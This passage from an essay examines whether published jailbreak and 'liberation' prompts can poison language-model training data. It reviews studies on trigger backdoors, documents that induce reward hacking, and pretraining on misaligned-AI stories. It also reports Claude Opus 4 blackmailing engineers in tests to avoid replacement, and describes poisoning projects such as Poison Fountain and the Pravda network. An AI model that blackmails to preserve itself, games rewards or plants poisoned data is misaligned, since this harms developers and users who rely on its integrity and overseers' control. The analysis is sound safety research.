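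Training on prompts could still change the answers indirectly, since the model uses the same weights to produce both prompts and answers. Tan and colleagues found that a model doesn't always need to see harmful answers to learn to give them. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on data in which some harmful questions ended with a trigger word and had only "Sure" as the reply. About 50 such examples were enough. When the trigger followed new harmful questions, the models said "Sure" and often went on to answer, in up to about 80 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly said "Sure" and stopped. But these models had seen an assistant agree, and they had seen it in fine-tuning. Most prompt files don't show an assistant agreeing, although a prompt with instructions to begin the reply with certain words comes closer.

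Hu's results also make the missing answers less reassuring, because plain statements of a rule worked better than dialogues that demonstrated it. A liberation prompt may state that the AI answers everything once it has read a certain line, and a model could perhaps learn from this as it does from other descriptions. However, Hu's documents presented their rule as an established fact, in many styles, and all named the same command. Jailbreak prompts are written as orders to a particular model, and both the orders and the model may change from one file to the next.

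Even forum posts that include the chatbot's reply might not plant a trigger that survives safety training. Zhang's team included answers in about 100 million tokens of text with a consistent trigger, and the resulting compliance still didn't measurably survive. Someone publishing jailbreak text has much less of it, usually without answers, and developers may train the model to refuse the same prompts. This conclusion is uncertain mainly because Zhang's models were small and undertrained, and Hu's backdoor grew stronger in larger models.

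The publisher of detective novels could test the effect of missing answers without any harmful material. It would pretrain one model on data that included 1,000 requests for the murderer's name, each followed by "marzipan barometer" and the name. A second model would get the same requests and phrase without the names. The publisher would then train both models to keep endings secret and ask each about novels outside the 1,000 examples, with and without the phrase. If the phrase made only the first model reveal endings, the missing answers would have protected the second. If it made both reveal them, publishing prompts alone would be more dangerous than the existing experiments suggest.

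## Whether stories of freed models weaken safety behaviour in general

A planted trigger helps only the people who type it. But a model trained on many published accounts of chatbots abandoning their rules could also become slightly more willing to break its own, regardless of who asks or how they word the request.

A small rise in compliance across all harmful requests can do more harm than a powerful trigger. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmful requests a year and complies with 2 percent of them. If people use a trigger in 200 of those requests and it raises compliance to 90 percent, the chatbot gives 176 extra harmful answers. If compliance instead rises from 2 to 3 percent across all requests, it gives 10,000 extra. The developer would also have no strange phrase to search for, and each extra answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

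### Learning behaviour from descriptions

Developers usually teach a chatbot how to behave by training it on examples of the behaviour they want. Stories could shift its behaviour only through what researchers call out-of-context reasoning, in which a model trains on statements about how a certain AI acts and later acts that way without having seen an example. The term refers to the model's context, or prompt, because the information comes from training, not from the prompt.

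Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave an early demonstration. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of them. They described one, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no examples of it doing so. They then prompted the model to answer English questions as Pangolin and counted a German reply as a success.

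When trained on 300 identical copies of each description, the model did the right task in at most 6 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When it was trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, the success rate was 17 percent. Larger models did better. Even the smallest learned to recall what each chatbot was supposed to do, but they were much worse at doing it.

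Because the prompts named the chatbot, these descriptions worked more like a trigger than a broad shift. Another experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows how a trigger can become a broad shift. They fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, on the descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point and a German one earned 10 more, though the prompt never mentioned German. Models trained on Pangolin's description found the larger reward and wrote 88 percent of their reviews in German after 500 training steps. Models without that description never found it. Afterwards, the successful models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

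The habit spread beyond Pangolin's name because the later training rewarded it. Safety training penalizes compliance with harmful requests, so later training would reinforce the behaviour in a story about a freed chatbot only if a badly designed reward encouraged compliance.

### Documents about a Claude that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same approach on a behaviour that developers worry about. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by overwriting the tests that are supposed to check its code. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

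The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents, one of about 150 million tokens describing a world in which Claude cheats whenever it can, and one of 92 million describing a world in which it never cheats. Both collections discussed cheating but contained no demonstrations of it. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one collection or the other and gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat.

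In the largest model of one series, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of cheating from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the opposite documents lowered it to 3.5 percent. In a version of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 percent and the second lowered it to 2.9 percent. But one model in the series did not cheat more after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and the researchers could not explain why.

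They then gave the Haiku models several kinds of realistic post-training. All of them removed the increase in attempts to overwrite tests, and all but one removed the increase in deception. In the exception, deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percent. Slight increases in milder forms of cheating remained, though some of these increases may have been due to chance. The researchers tested reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on conversations separately. They expect that a commercial developer would use both and so remove more of the effect.

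Fine-tuning may also hide a tendency without removing it. In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning made reasoning about rewards rare in all the models. The researchers then trained the models on a toy task that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those earlier trained on documents about a cheating Claude wrote about maximizing reward much more often than the others. Stories could therefore matter even if a newly released model refuses as reliably as before, because someone may later train it further.

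### Accounts of AI systems in general

The Anthropic team added its documents, all about Claude, at the end of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* tested text about AI systems in general and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. Some training mixtures included synthetic news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one collection and made a misaligned choice in the other, one that went against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

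The main test had 2,671 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action. The next table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. For the second measurement, the model was given the instruction "You are an AI assistant." Documents added "throughout" made up about 1 percent of the pretraining text. "Late" documents, about 500 million tokens, were added during roughly the last tenth of pretraining, and "last" documents were added in a short extra stage at the end.

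| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned AI added late | 67.2 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned AI added last | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Well-behaved AI added late | 6.0 | 20.2 |
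| Well-behaved AI added last | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Descriptions clearly changed what the pretrained models did, though post-training removed most of the damage. When the documents about misaligned AI came late or last, they raised the rate by 23 or 29 percentage points before post-training and by about 6 afterwards. With other instructions, the remaining increase was as large as 11 points. Good examples had a more lasting effect, and about four fifths of the improvement from adding them throughout remained after post-training.

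The documents closely matched the test, with an average of nearly 2,800 about misaligned AI for each question. On 1,503 textbook questions for which nobody had written matching documents, the finished models chose the misaligned action 41 percent of the time when the documents came late, 43 percent when they came last, and 39 percent with ordinary text. The study trained only one model on each mixture, so differences of a few points may partly be due to chance.

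The test did not measure refusals, which is its biggest limitation as evidence about jailbreaks. The post-training included about 110,000 conversations from datasets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, but little about the deception and power-seeking in the test questions. The misaligned tendencies may have survived because post-training hardly addressed them. A liberation story would have to weaken refusals, which safety training targets directly.

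### When bad examples make correction easier

In the table, including documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made the pretrained model slightly worse. Surprisingly, after post-training that model chose the misaligned action much less often than the one trained on ordinary text. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests an explanation from an earlier study of toxic language.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. With 10 percent of the data from 4chan, the pretrained model scored 49.5 out of 100 on a toxicity test, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean data. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, the 4chan model's score fell to 27.5, while the clean model's fell only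 to 38.9. With fine-tuning on sample conversations, the 4chan model's advantage was much smaller, at 37.6 compared with 39.3 for the clean model. The score after training on pairs rose again when 4chan supplied 20 percent of the data.

One hypothesis is that a model that rarely sees toxic text represents toxicity with some of the same internal features it uses for other subjects, so toxicity is hard to suppress without affecting those subjects too. More examples would give the model a more distinct representation of toxicity, which later training could target. Similarly, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but also somewhat worse at recognizing it.

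Both effects can fit into one simplified picture. Imagine that a chatbot answers each request either as an ordinary assistant or, with probability *w*, as a freed one. If the two comply with harmful requests at rates *a* and *f*, the overall compliance rate is

*w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *a*.

Suppose the freed character complies with 90 percent of harmful requests and the ordinary assistant with 1 percent. If *w*, the probability that the chatbot acts as the freed character, is 1 percent, the chatbot complies with about 1.9 percent of harmful requests. Stories that double *w* raise this to 2.8 percent. But the stories may also make the freed character easier for the model to distinguish from the ordinary assistant, which would help safety training suppress it. If safety training then reduced *w* to 0.1 percent, the chatbot would comply with about 1.1 percent of harmful requests, less than if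 it had never trained on the stories.

Li's team also attacked its models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Without further correction, the attack worked on 80 percent of prompts for the clean model and 82 percent for the one trained on 4chan posts. With steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, the rates fell to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan one. But the test used only 200 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is about 5 points and the 4chan model's 7.5-point advantage could be chance. 4chan posts also differ from liberation stories. They are mostly people insulting one another, so they set a bad example of how to write, but they don't describe how an AI behaves, as liberation stories do.

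### Evidence from 2026

In tests set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Anthropic believed the source was internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, earlier models had tried blackmail in up to 96 percent of tests, but no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had done so.

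Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that part of the remedy was training on documents about Claude's constitution (a text setting out the values Anthropic wants the model to have) and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. This training improved Claude's behaviour even in tests that looked nothing like the training text. The result is good evidence that descriptions of AIs can improve a commercial model, but weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, because good stories might help whatever the cause.

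*Alignment Pretraining* had less success with fiction. One of its collections consisted of public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion. These stories improved behaviour far less than documents that described specific decisions, perhaps because they were mostly plot and scenery. They also didn't resemble the test questions, which may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's models are presumably far larger, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

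Attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several studies that trained models on synthetic documents between pretraining and post-training. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning in one study, but in another they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. The paper also notes that models can learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. This could matter for liberation prompts, since much of their content is the claim that the model is not bound by its rules.

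*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier research in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat-like tests but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer who checked only whether a chatbot refused harmful questions could therefore miss an effect of stories about freed models that appeared when the same model had a long task and access to files.

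### What carries over to stories of captivity

Jailbreakers supply far less text than these experiments used. All the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found come to about 780,000 tokens. In Anthropic's study, most of the change in cheating came within the first 59 million tokens of training, about 75 times as many, and the models saw that text in a concentrated block at the end. The late documents in *Alignment Pretraining* contained more than 600 times as much text as the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues found. A fixed number of documents was enough for Souly's simple triggers, but *Alignment Pretraining* leaves open whether a fixed amount of text can change a general disposition.

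Copying the same prompt would not make up for the small volume, even if the copies escaped deduplication. Berglund's model learned almost nothing usable from 300 identical descriptions. Reworded versions would probably work better, and articles about jailbreaking already supply some, because each one that explains in new words how a jailbreaker freed a chatbot paraphrases the same claim. Even a disapproving article could therefore contribute more to a broad shift than another copy of L1B3RT4S.

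Models also train on a great deal of other writing about AI. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data, or roughly 46 billion tokens. The blocklist was deliberately broad, but even if only a tenth of the flagged text was really about AI, that would still be about 6,000 times as much text as Shen's jailbreaks. Some of it already describes machines that rebel against their makers, as science fiction did long before DAN. Prompt collections will probably have little extra effect unless they teach models something that the older stories don't.

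Other training text may also contradict these stories. In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two fictional news outlets described the same chatbots differently. When other training text agreed with one outlet 75 percent of the time, the model repeated that outlet's descriptions of new chatbots 92 percent of the time. The experiment tested only what the model recalled, not how it acted. Still, training on many ordinary conversations in which chatbots refuse requests may lead a model to discount a prompt's claim that chatbots answer everything.

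Finally, a story should have more effect if the model treats it as a description of itself. Berglund's team compares this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs a daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Anthropic's documents named Claude, and *Alignment Pretraining* told its models that they were AI assistants. In some of that study's stories, the virtuous character had a made-up name, and the model behaved better if the researchers told it that it was that character.

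Many jailbreaks don't fit this condition well. Text about DAN describes a character who does what ChatGPT normally won't, so it also describes ChatGPT as a system that refuses. Little in that text connects DAN to a new model from another company, which might instead learn that real assistants refuse. Liberation prompts could have more effect, because they address the reader as an AI whose true self has been suppressed and often name a current product. But that product may be two versions old by the time a developer trains a later model on the prompt.

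Public writing about a model sometimes seems to affect its successors. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes Anthropic researchers who saw signs in some of their tests that earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour. Those papers describe in detail how AI systems misbehave, so they resemble the documents in the experiments more than a page of orders to a chatbot does.

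### Testing liberation text directly

No published study appears to have trained a model on stories of liberation and then measured its refusals. In the closest work, *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) fine-tuned models on writing about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation, but measured how they conducted conversations. It also describes a study in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims of consciousness. Those models expressed sadness about shutdown, disliked having their reasoning monitored and wanted more autonomy, although none of this was explicit in the training text. They still cooperated on practical tasks. A chatbot could therefore learn to talk as if it were held captive and still refuse harmful requests.

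*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives more cause for concern. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on statements that a misaligned version of the model had made about itself. The original model then became misaligned too, mostly in tasks where it acted as an agent. Statements from an ordinary GPT-4.1 didn't have this effect. But text written by a misaligned model can pass on that model's tendencies even when the content looks harmless, so the result doesn't show that what the statements said caused the misalignment. A human jailbreaker's writing would not pass on a model's tendencies in this way.

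A direct experiment could start with the pretrained models that *Alignment Pretraining* released, including one whose training data contained little discussion of AI. Researchers would continue training copies of each on one of four collections of equal size:

- stories in which an AI assistant escapes its safety training and then answers everything;
- the same plots about a museum guide who throws away the official script;
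- stories in which the assistant considers escaping but keeps its rules;
- factual articles about the history of computing.

The stories would contain no harmful answers and no recurring name or phrase, so that any effect came from the description rather than from demonstrations or a trigger. Every copy of the model would then receive the same post-training, including training to refuse harmful requests. If the first collection increased compliance and the museum stories did not, the increase would come from the account of how AI behaves rather than from a general theme of disobedience. If the first collection increased compliance before post-training but reduced it afterwards, liberation stories would have an effect similar to that of Li's toxic data.

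The test would need about 3,800 requests for each model to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 2 to 3 percent at the usual standard of significance. Researchers should also include harmless requests, because a model that had become more obliging in general would answer more of those too. They should include agent tasks as well, since a shift might be easier to see there.

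Cost limits experiments on this question but does not rule them out. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial language to study how pretraining affects later misalignment, because its researchers considered a large enough experiment in ordinary language too expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* put the cost of training one of its models from scratch at about $35,000. Adding stories to an existing model would cost much less, and that team paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of synthetic text. Researchers could therefore afford to train several copies on each collection of stories to check whether the result depended on chance.

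They could then reduce the amount of text from 500 million tokens to 50 million, 5 million and finally 780,000, the size of Shen's whole collection of jailbreaks. The stories would name the model under test in some runs and an older model in others. At least one set of models should train on the stories from the start of pretraining, because that is when a web crawl would supply most of them, and because documents about misaligned AI had opposite effects on the finished model depending on when it trained on them.

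## Whether seeding is data poisoning

Figueroa called the R1 case data poisoning, and Pliny used the same term about his repository. People who use the term agree that it covers a criminal who plants a backdoor in a company's training data. Less obvious cases are harder to settle because published definitions differ on what the author must intend and on whether the model has to change.

### What the definitions require

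The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a vocabulary of attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. It lists, as one possible result, a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak.

The definition implies intent by using the word "adversary", which the glossary doesn't define. But the document excludes flaws that arise without adversarial use, such as ordinary inaccuracy, so an adversary must be someone working against the system. Under this definition, an adversary whose text is in the training data has poisoned the data even if the model learns nothing from the text.

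Data poisoning doesn't require a break-in either. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who buys expired web addresses from which a dataset still collects files, then puts new content there. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01 percent of either of two large image datasets this way for about $60.

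OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, includes purpose in its definition of poisoning. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* says poisoning occurs when someone manipulates training data "to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". However, the examples on the same page include users who "unknowingly" give away private information and developers who train on unverified data, none of whom are trying to introduce such flaws. These examples are probably best read as related risks, because the page is a checklist for companies, which have to deal with bad data whoever supplied it.

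Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator give the strictest definition of data poisoning. They say adversaries "intentionally embed malicious or misleading data" in a training set, which changes the model's output. They therefore needed to show that Pliny meant his repository to have this effect, but they never discuss his intent.

*In the face of rampant AI* (2026), a Stuff article by three Monash University academics, defines data poisoning for general readers as deliberately inserting misleading, biased or nonsensical content into training data to make a model's output worse.

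| Definition | Required purpose | Must the text enter training data? | Must the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Working against the system | Yes | No |
| OWASP | Introducing a weakness or bias | Yes | No |
| Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator | Embedding malicious or misleading data | Yes | Yes |
| Stuff | Making the output worse | Yes | No |

Researchers use the term in much the same way. Hu and colleagues describe pretraining poisoning as the work of an outsider who puts content on the web. They say that poisoning the later stages of training requires access that ordinary web users don't have. Someone without that access can therefore still be a poisoner, but only of pretraining data.

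Who counts as the adversary is less clear. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a way for programmers to poison their own code, so that anyone who trains a model on it without permission gets a worse model. The paper calls the people doing the training the "adversaries". A definition of data poisoning that relies on the word "adversary" therefore depends on whose side the writer takes.

A definition of data poisoning that avoids this problem is *placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour against the developer's wishes*. It specifies whose wishes count, and it includes attempts that fail or are well intentioned.

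### The argument against Pliny

To show that Pliny intentionally and successfully poisoned a model, a critic would have to establish four claims:

1. He published the text so that models would absorb it.
2. A later model absorbed it.
3. The text weakened that model's safety behaviour.
4. He published it in order to weaken safety behaviour.

The obvious objection to the claim about publishing for absorption is that publication serves disclosure. A public jailbreak shows users and developers where a model is weak, and Pliny mostly gives reasons of this kind. But he could also have another purpose. Disclosure explains why he posts the prompts, but not why he would add "latent space seeds", if he meant by that what his hosts apparently thought he meant. The objection works well for the repository as a whole, but is weaker for anything he has added since early 2025 for the pleasure of imagining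 models learning it.

A developer that chooses to train on public text has not agreed to be sabotaged. Pliny's defenders can point out that nobody made DeepSeek download anything, and argue that a company that trains on strangers' writing without reading it has accepted the risk. But suppose a cookbook publisher copies recipes from websites without testing them. The retired cook finds out and posts a soup recipe with ten times the usual salt, hoping the publisher will take it. If the publisher prints it, the publisher has been careless, but the cook has still spoiled the book on purpose.

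The defence is stronger when the author has told crawlers to stay away. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, serves corrupted text to crawlers. By default, it also lists the corrupted pages in the site's robots.txt file, so only developers who ignore this explicit request not to crawl them end up with the bad text. Pliny can't use this version of the defence, because his licence invites anyone to reuse his prompts.

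Another objection is that a lab seems to have planted the text itself if it finds a jailbreak, adds a refusal and uses the pair in safety training. But controlling the answers does not always protect a developer from poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam with words common in legitimate email. The filter learned from these messages, all labelled as spam, and began to block legitimate email too.

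A jailbreaker could try the same trick on the start-ups that copy the BASI server. If a start-up trained its guardrail on prompts full of ordinary words, the guardrail might learn to flag innocent questions. Nothing Pliny has said suggests he wants this. When a lab trains a model to refuse his prompts, the model may learn his name, but its safety behaviour should get stronger. The objection therefore weakens the claim that his text made a model less safe much more than the claim that a model absorbed it. There was already little evidence that the text made a model less safe, since Zhang and Rando's team could not make a planted jailbreak survive safety training even with the harmful answers included.

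### Wanting to be known and wanting to do damage

The claim about Pliny's aim is the hardest to establish. His signature and his talk of a "latent space ghost" could be a playful way to get his name seen, with no intent to damage the models.

Playfulness alone isn't much of a defence. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages and Holocaust denial. Some of them presumably thought this was funny, but Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 still described it to The Stack as an earlier case of poisoned data. However, Tay's users were having fun making a chatbot say vile things, whereas Pliny has described enjoying the spread of his name and his divider.

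His opinion of safety training complicates this. He thinks refusals protect nobody and make models worse, so he would probably be pleased if his text weakened them. But he could be pleased by that result without having published the text to cause it.

Wanting to be known is not always harmless either. A novelist who hopes that chatbots will be able to describe her books is not a poisoner under any reasonable definition. But if she fills her website with text designed to make chatbots mention her books in answers about plumbing, the developer would not want that. Under the NIST vocabulary, it would be an integrity violation, in which a system performs badly against its intended objectives and produces what the attacker wants.

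Pliny's story about WhatsApp is closer to the plumbing example. If he published his divider so that it would turn up in strangers' messages, he was attempting a minor form of data poisoning, even if he never wanted models to answer more harmful requests. But he told the story as something that had happened and amused him, so it is weak evidence that he planned it. Critics would still have a better case for accusing him of this than of trying to weaken safety behaviour.

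### Attempts, poisoned data and changed models

The term "data poisoning" is ambiguous, since the data can be poisoned while the model trained on it is unharmed. Similarly, in everyday speech, a person who puts poison in a soup that nobody eats has poisoned the soup but only attempted to poison someone.

Each stage requires different evidence. An author's statements can show an attempt. Showing that the data contains the text requires access to the dataset or to an archive the developer is known to have used. Showing that the text changed the model requires comparing that model with one that never trained on the text. The R1 report provides none of this evidence.

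A seeder may have tried to do harm even if the text had no effect, which is another reason to keep the stages apart. Someone who posts thousands of documents meant to make chatbots give dangerous medical advice has done something wrong even if every developer filters the documents out.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, says on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project regards machine intelligence as a threat to the human species. It asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to bad training data, including code with logic errors. A member told The Register that the project was a "weapon" and that its participants worked for major American AI companies.

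When the project began, Landymore wrote, it was unclear how many websites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the bad data. Later measurements give some reason to take the project seriously. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5 percent of the code samples it examined. The researchers also ran Poison Fountain's code through a public pipeline for cleaning training data, which checks the form of a file but not whether the code works. 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code passed, compared with 95.0 percent of real GitHub code.

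The study also traced the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits, tools that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Material from such tools can therefore reach pretraining data, though in tiny amounts, and none of this shows that a model became worse at programming.

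Poison Fountain is therefore an open attempt at poisoning, and its output has reached at least a public archive. Under the NIST and OWASP definitions, it becomes data poisoning as soon as a developer trains on that output. Figueroa and Pliny's definition would also require the model to change as a result. The members' belief that they are protecting humanity doesn't affect whether their project meets any of these definitions, although it may matter a great deal to whether their actions are justified.

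The Nepenthes page is harder to classify. A website owner may set up a tarpit only to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. An owner who does this did not intend to change a model and has not poisoned anyone's data, even though nonsense from the site is now in a training set.

Projects like Poison Fountain also seem unusual among opponents of AI. In the Reddit communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, only 4.6 percent of the anti-AI actions the researchers identified involved data poisoning. People more often discussed cloaking, which alters an image to interfere with models that train on it.

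### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items of Russian propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, says the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape chatbots' answers. The paper notes that the network's English-language site gives crawlers a directory of its pages. Websites commonly do this to attract search engines, so the directory is only weak evidence of an interest in AI training.

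If DFRLab is right about the network's purpose, the network is an example of seeding. Whether it has affected any model's training is disputed, because a chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have just found it through a web search. According to DFRLab, previous investigations by NewsGuard, the American Sunlight Project, and DFRLab itself with the research group CheckFirst showed that Russian propaganda can reach chatbots through search. A developer can deal with that by blocking the websites.

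Writers often miss this difference. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about how well technology reporters, himself included, could eat hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated his claims less than 24 hours later. As with Mark Riedl's hidden joke, that was too soon for training, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching, even though the post's title refers to training data.

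DFRLab looked for evidence of training and found that Common Crawl held only 37 of Pravda's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It could not test whether a model had memorized them, because the large model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published. DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence about Pravda.

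The researchers had better evidence about an older article, published in January 2023 by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, which made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When the researchers gave Llama the opening sentence, the model wrote the rest almost word for word, so its training data almost certainly included the article or copies of it. But as far as anyone knows, RT wrote the article for human readers, so it is poor evidence of deliberate seeding.

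Another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, and DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them, since a model usually has to train on a text many times before it can reproduce it. The model also failed to reproduce pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge, because the archived pages are empty. The originals load their text with a script that Common Crawl's bot doesn't run.

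The Pravda network has therefore reached about the same stage as Poison Fountain. Its articles are in an archive that many developers use, but it is unknown whether they have changed a model. Its likely aim is to change particular beliefs, so the effect still to be shown is a model repeating the network's claims with search switched off.

### Safety papers and hopeful stories

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper that quotes ten jailbreaks in full. A crawler collects the paper, and a model later trained on it becomes slightly more willing to comply with the jailbreaks. The researcher foresaw that models might train on the paper but wanted only to inform other researchers. This is not poisoning under any of the four definitions, because the researcher was not trying to harm a model.

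A definition based on effects alone would give a different answer, but it would also count newspaper articles and much science fiction as poison whenever they made a model worse. The word would then be of little use for deciding who did something wrong.

But a developer cleaning a dataset has little reason to care about the author's purpose. The ten jailbreaks in the paper may be identical to ten in L1B3RT4S, and a filter checks only the text. This is probably why OWASP's examples of poisoning include accidents. A researcher who wants to help developers filter out the paper can add a canary string to it. Leaving the string out may be careless, but that is different from poisoning.

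Hopeful stories raise the opposite problem. Someone might publish stories in which AI systems are honest and accept correction, hoping that later models will learn from them. *Alignment Pretraining* found that enough synthetic documents about well-behaved AI can have this effect. Because the writer intends to change the model's behaviour, these stories would count as poisoning if poisoning meant influencing a model without permission.

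Under the definition based on the developer's wishes, the stories aren't data poisoning if the developer would welcome the change, so the answer can vary from one company to another. For example, a company that sells advertising through its chatbot would object to stories about an AI that refuses to write advertisements because it considers them dishonest. A writer who knew this would be poisoning that company's data, even with good intentions.

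Judging seeding by the developer's wishes gives a clear answer, whereas people disagree about whether a change makes a model better or worse. Pliny thinks a model with fewer refusals is better, so by his standard even deliberate seeding that removed them all would be an improvement. Calling something data poisoning on this basis doesn't mean it is morally wrong. If a company built a chatbot to cheat pensioners, text that made it honest would be data poisoning and could well be justified.

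The next table gives the verdict in each case. A "yes" assumes that the text has entered a model's training data.

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP | Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator | Against the developer's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks posted so that models can say who wrote them | No | No | No | No |
| A signature posted so that models write it in unrelated messages | Yes | Probably | Only if a model does so | Yes |
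| Jailbreaks posted to weaken refusals | Yes | Yes | Only if refusals weaken | Yes |
| A safety paper that quotes jailbreaks | No | No | No | No |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Yes | Effect not shown | Yes |
| The Pravda network, if DFRLab is right about its aim | Yes | Yes | Effect not shown | Yes |
| Hopeful stories the developer would welcome | No | No | No | No |
| Hopeful stories the developer would reject | Possibly | Possibly, as a bias | No, unless misleading | Yes |

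Stuff's definition gives the same answers as OWASP's in most of these cases, but it leaves open who decides whether output is worse.

### What the law might do

None of these definitions settles a legal question, and the NIST document states that it sets no legal standard. According to Stuff, the EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, but such legal duties generally fall on developers and other organizations. It is less clear how the law treats individuals who poison data. The Monash academics think that criminal penalties may apply under American or British computer-misuse laws, and that interfering with a model would probably break AI companies' terms of service. They name no case of a court applying such a law to someone for posting text on a public website.

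Posting a web page requires no break-in, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove an offence that depends on unauthorized access. An offence based on intentional damage would fit better, but the prosecutor would have to show what the author intended and probably that the text harmed a particular system. Poison Fountain has put its intention in writing, but in Pliny's case both the intention and the harm would be in dispute.

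The Monash academics also argue that data poisoning could sometimes be justified as civil disobedience, if AI companies cause serious injustice with the state's approval. They compare it to workers' sabotage, such as hotel staff putting salt in sugar bowls. They acknowledge that people trust chatbots too much, so a poisoned model may mislead the public whom the protest is supposed to protect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* similarly warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Unlike a hotel guest who tastes salt in the sugar, someone who gets a wrong answer from a poisoned chatbot may never notice.
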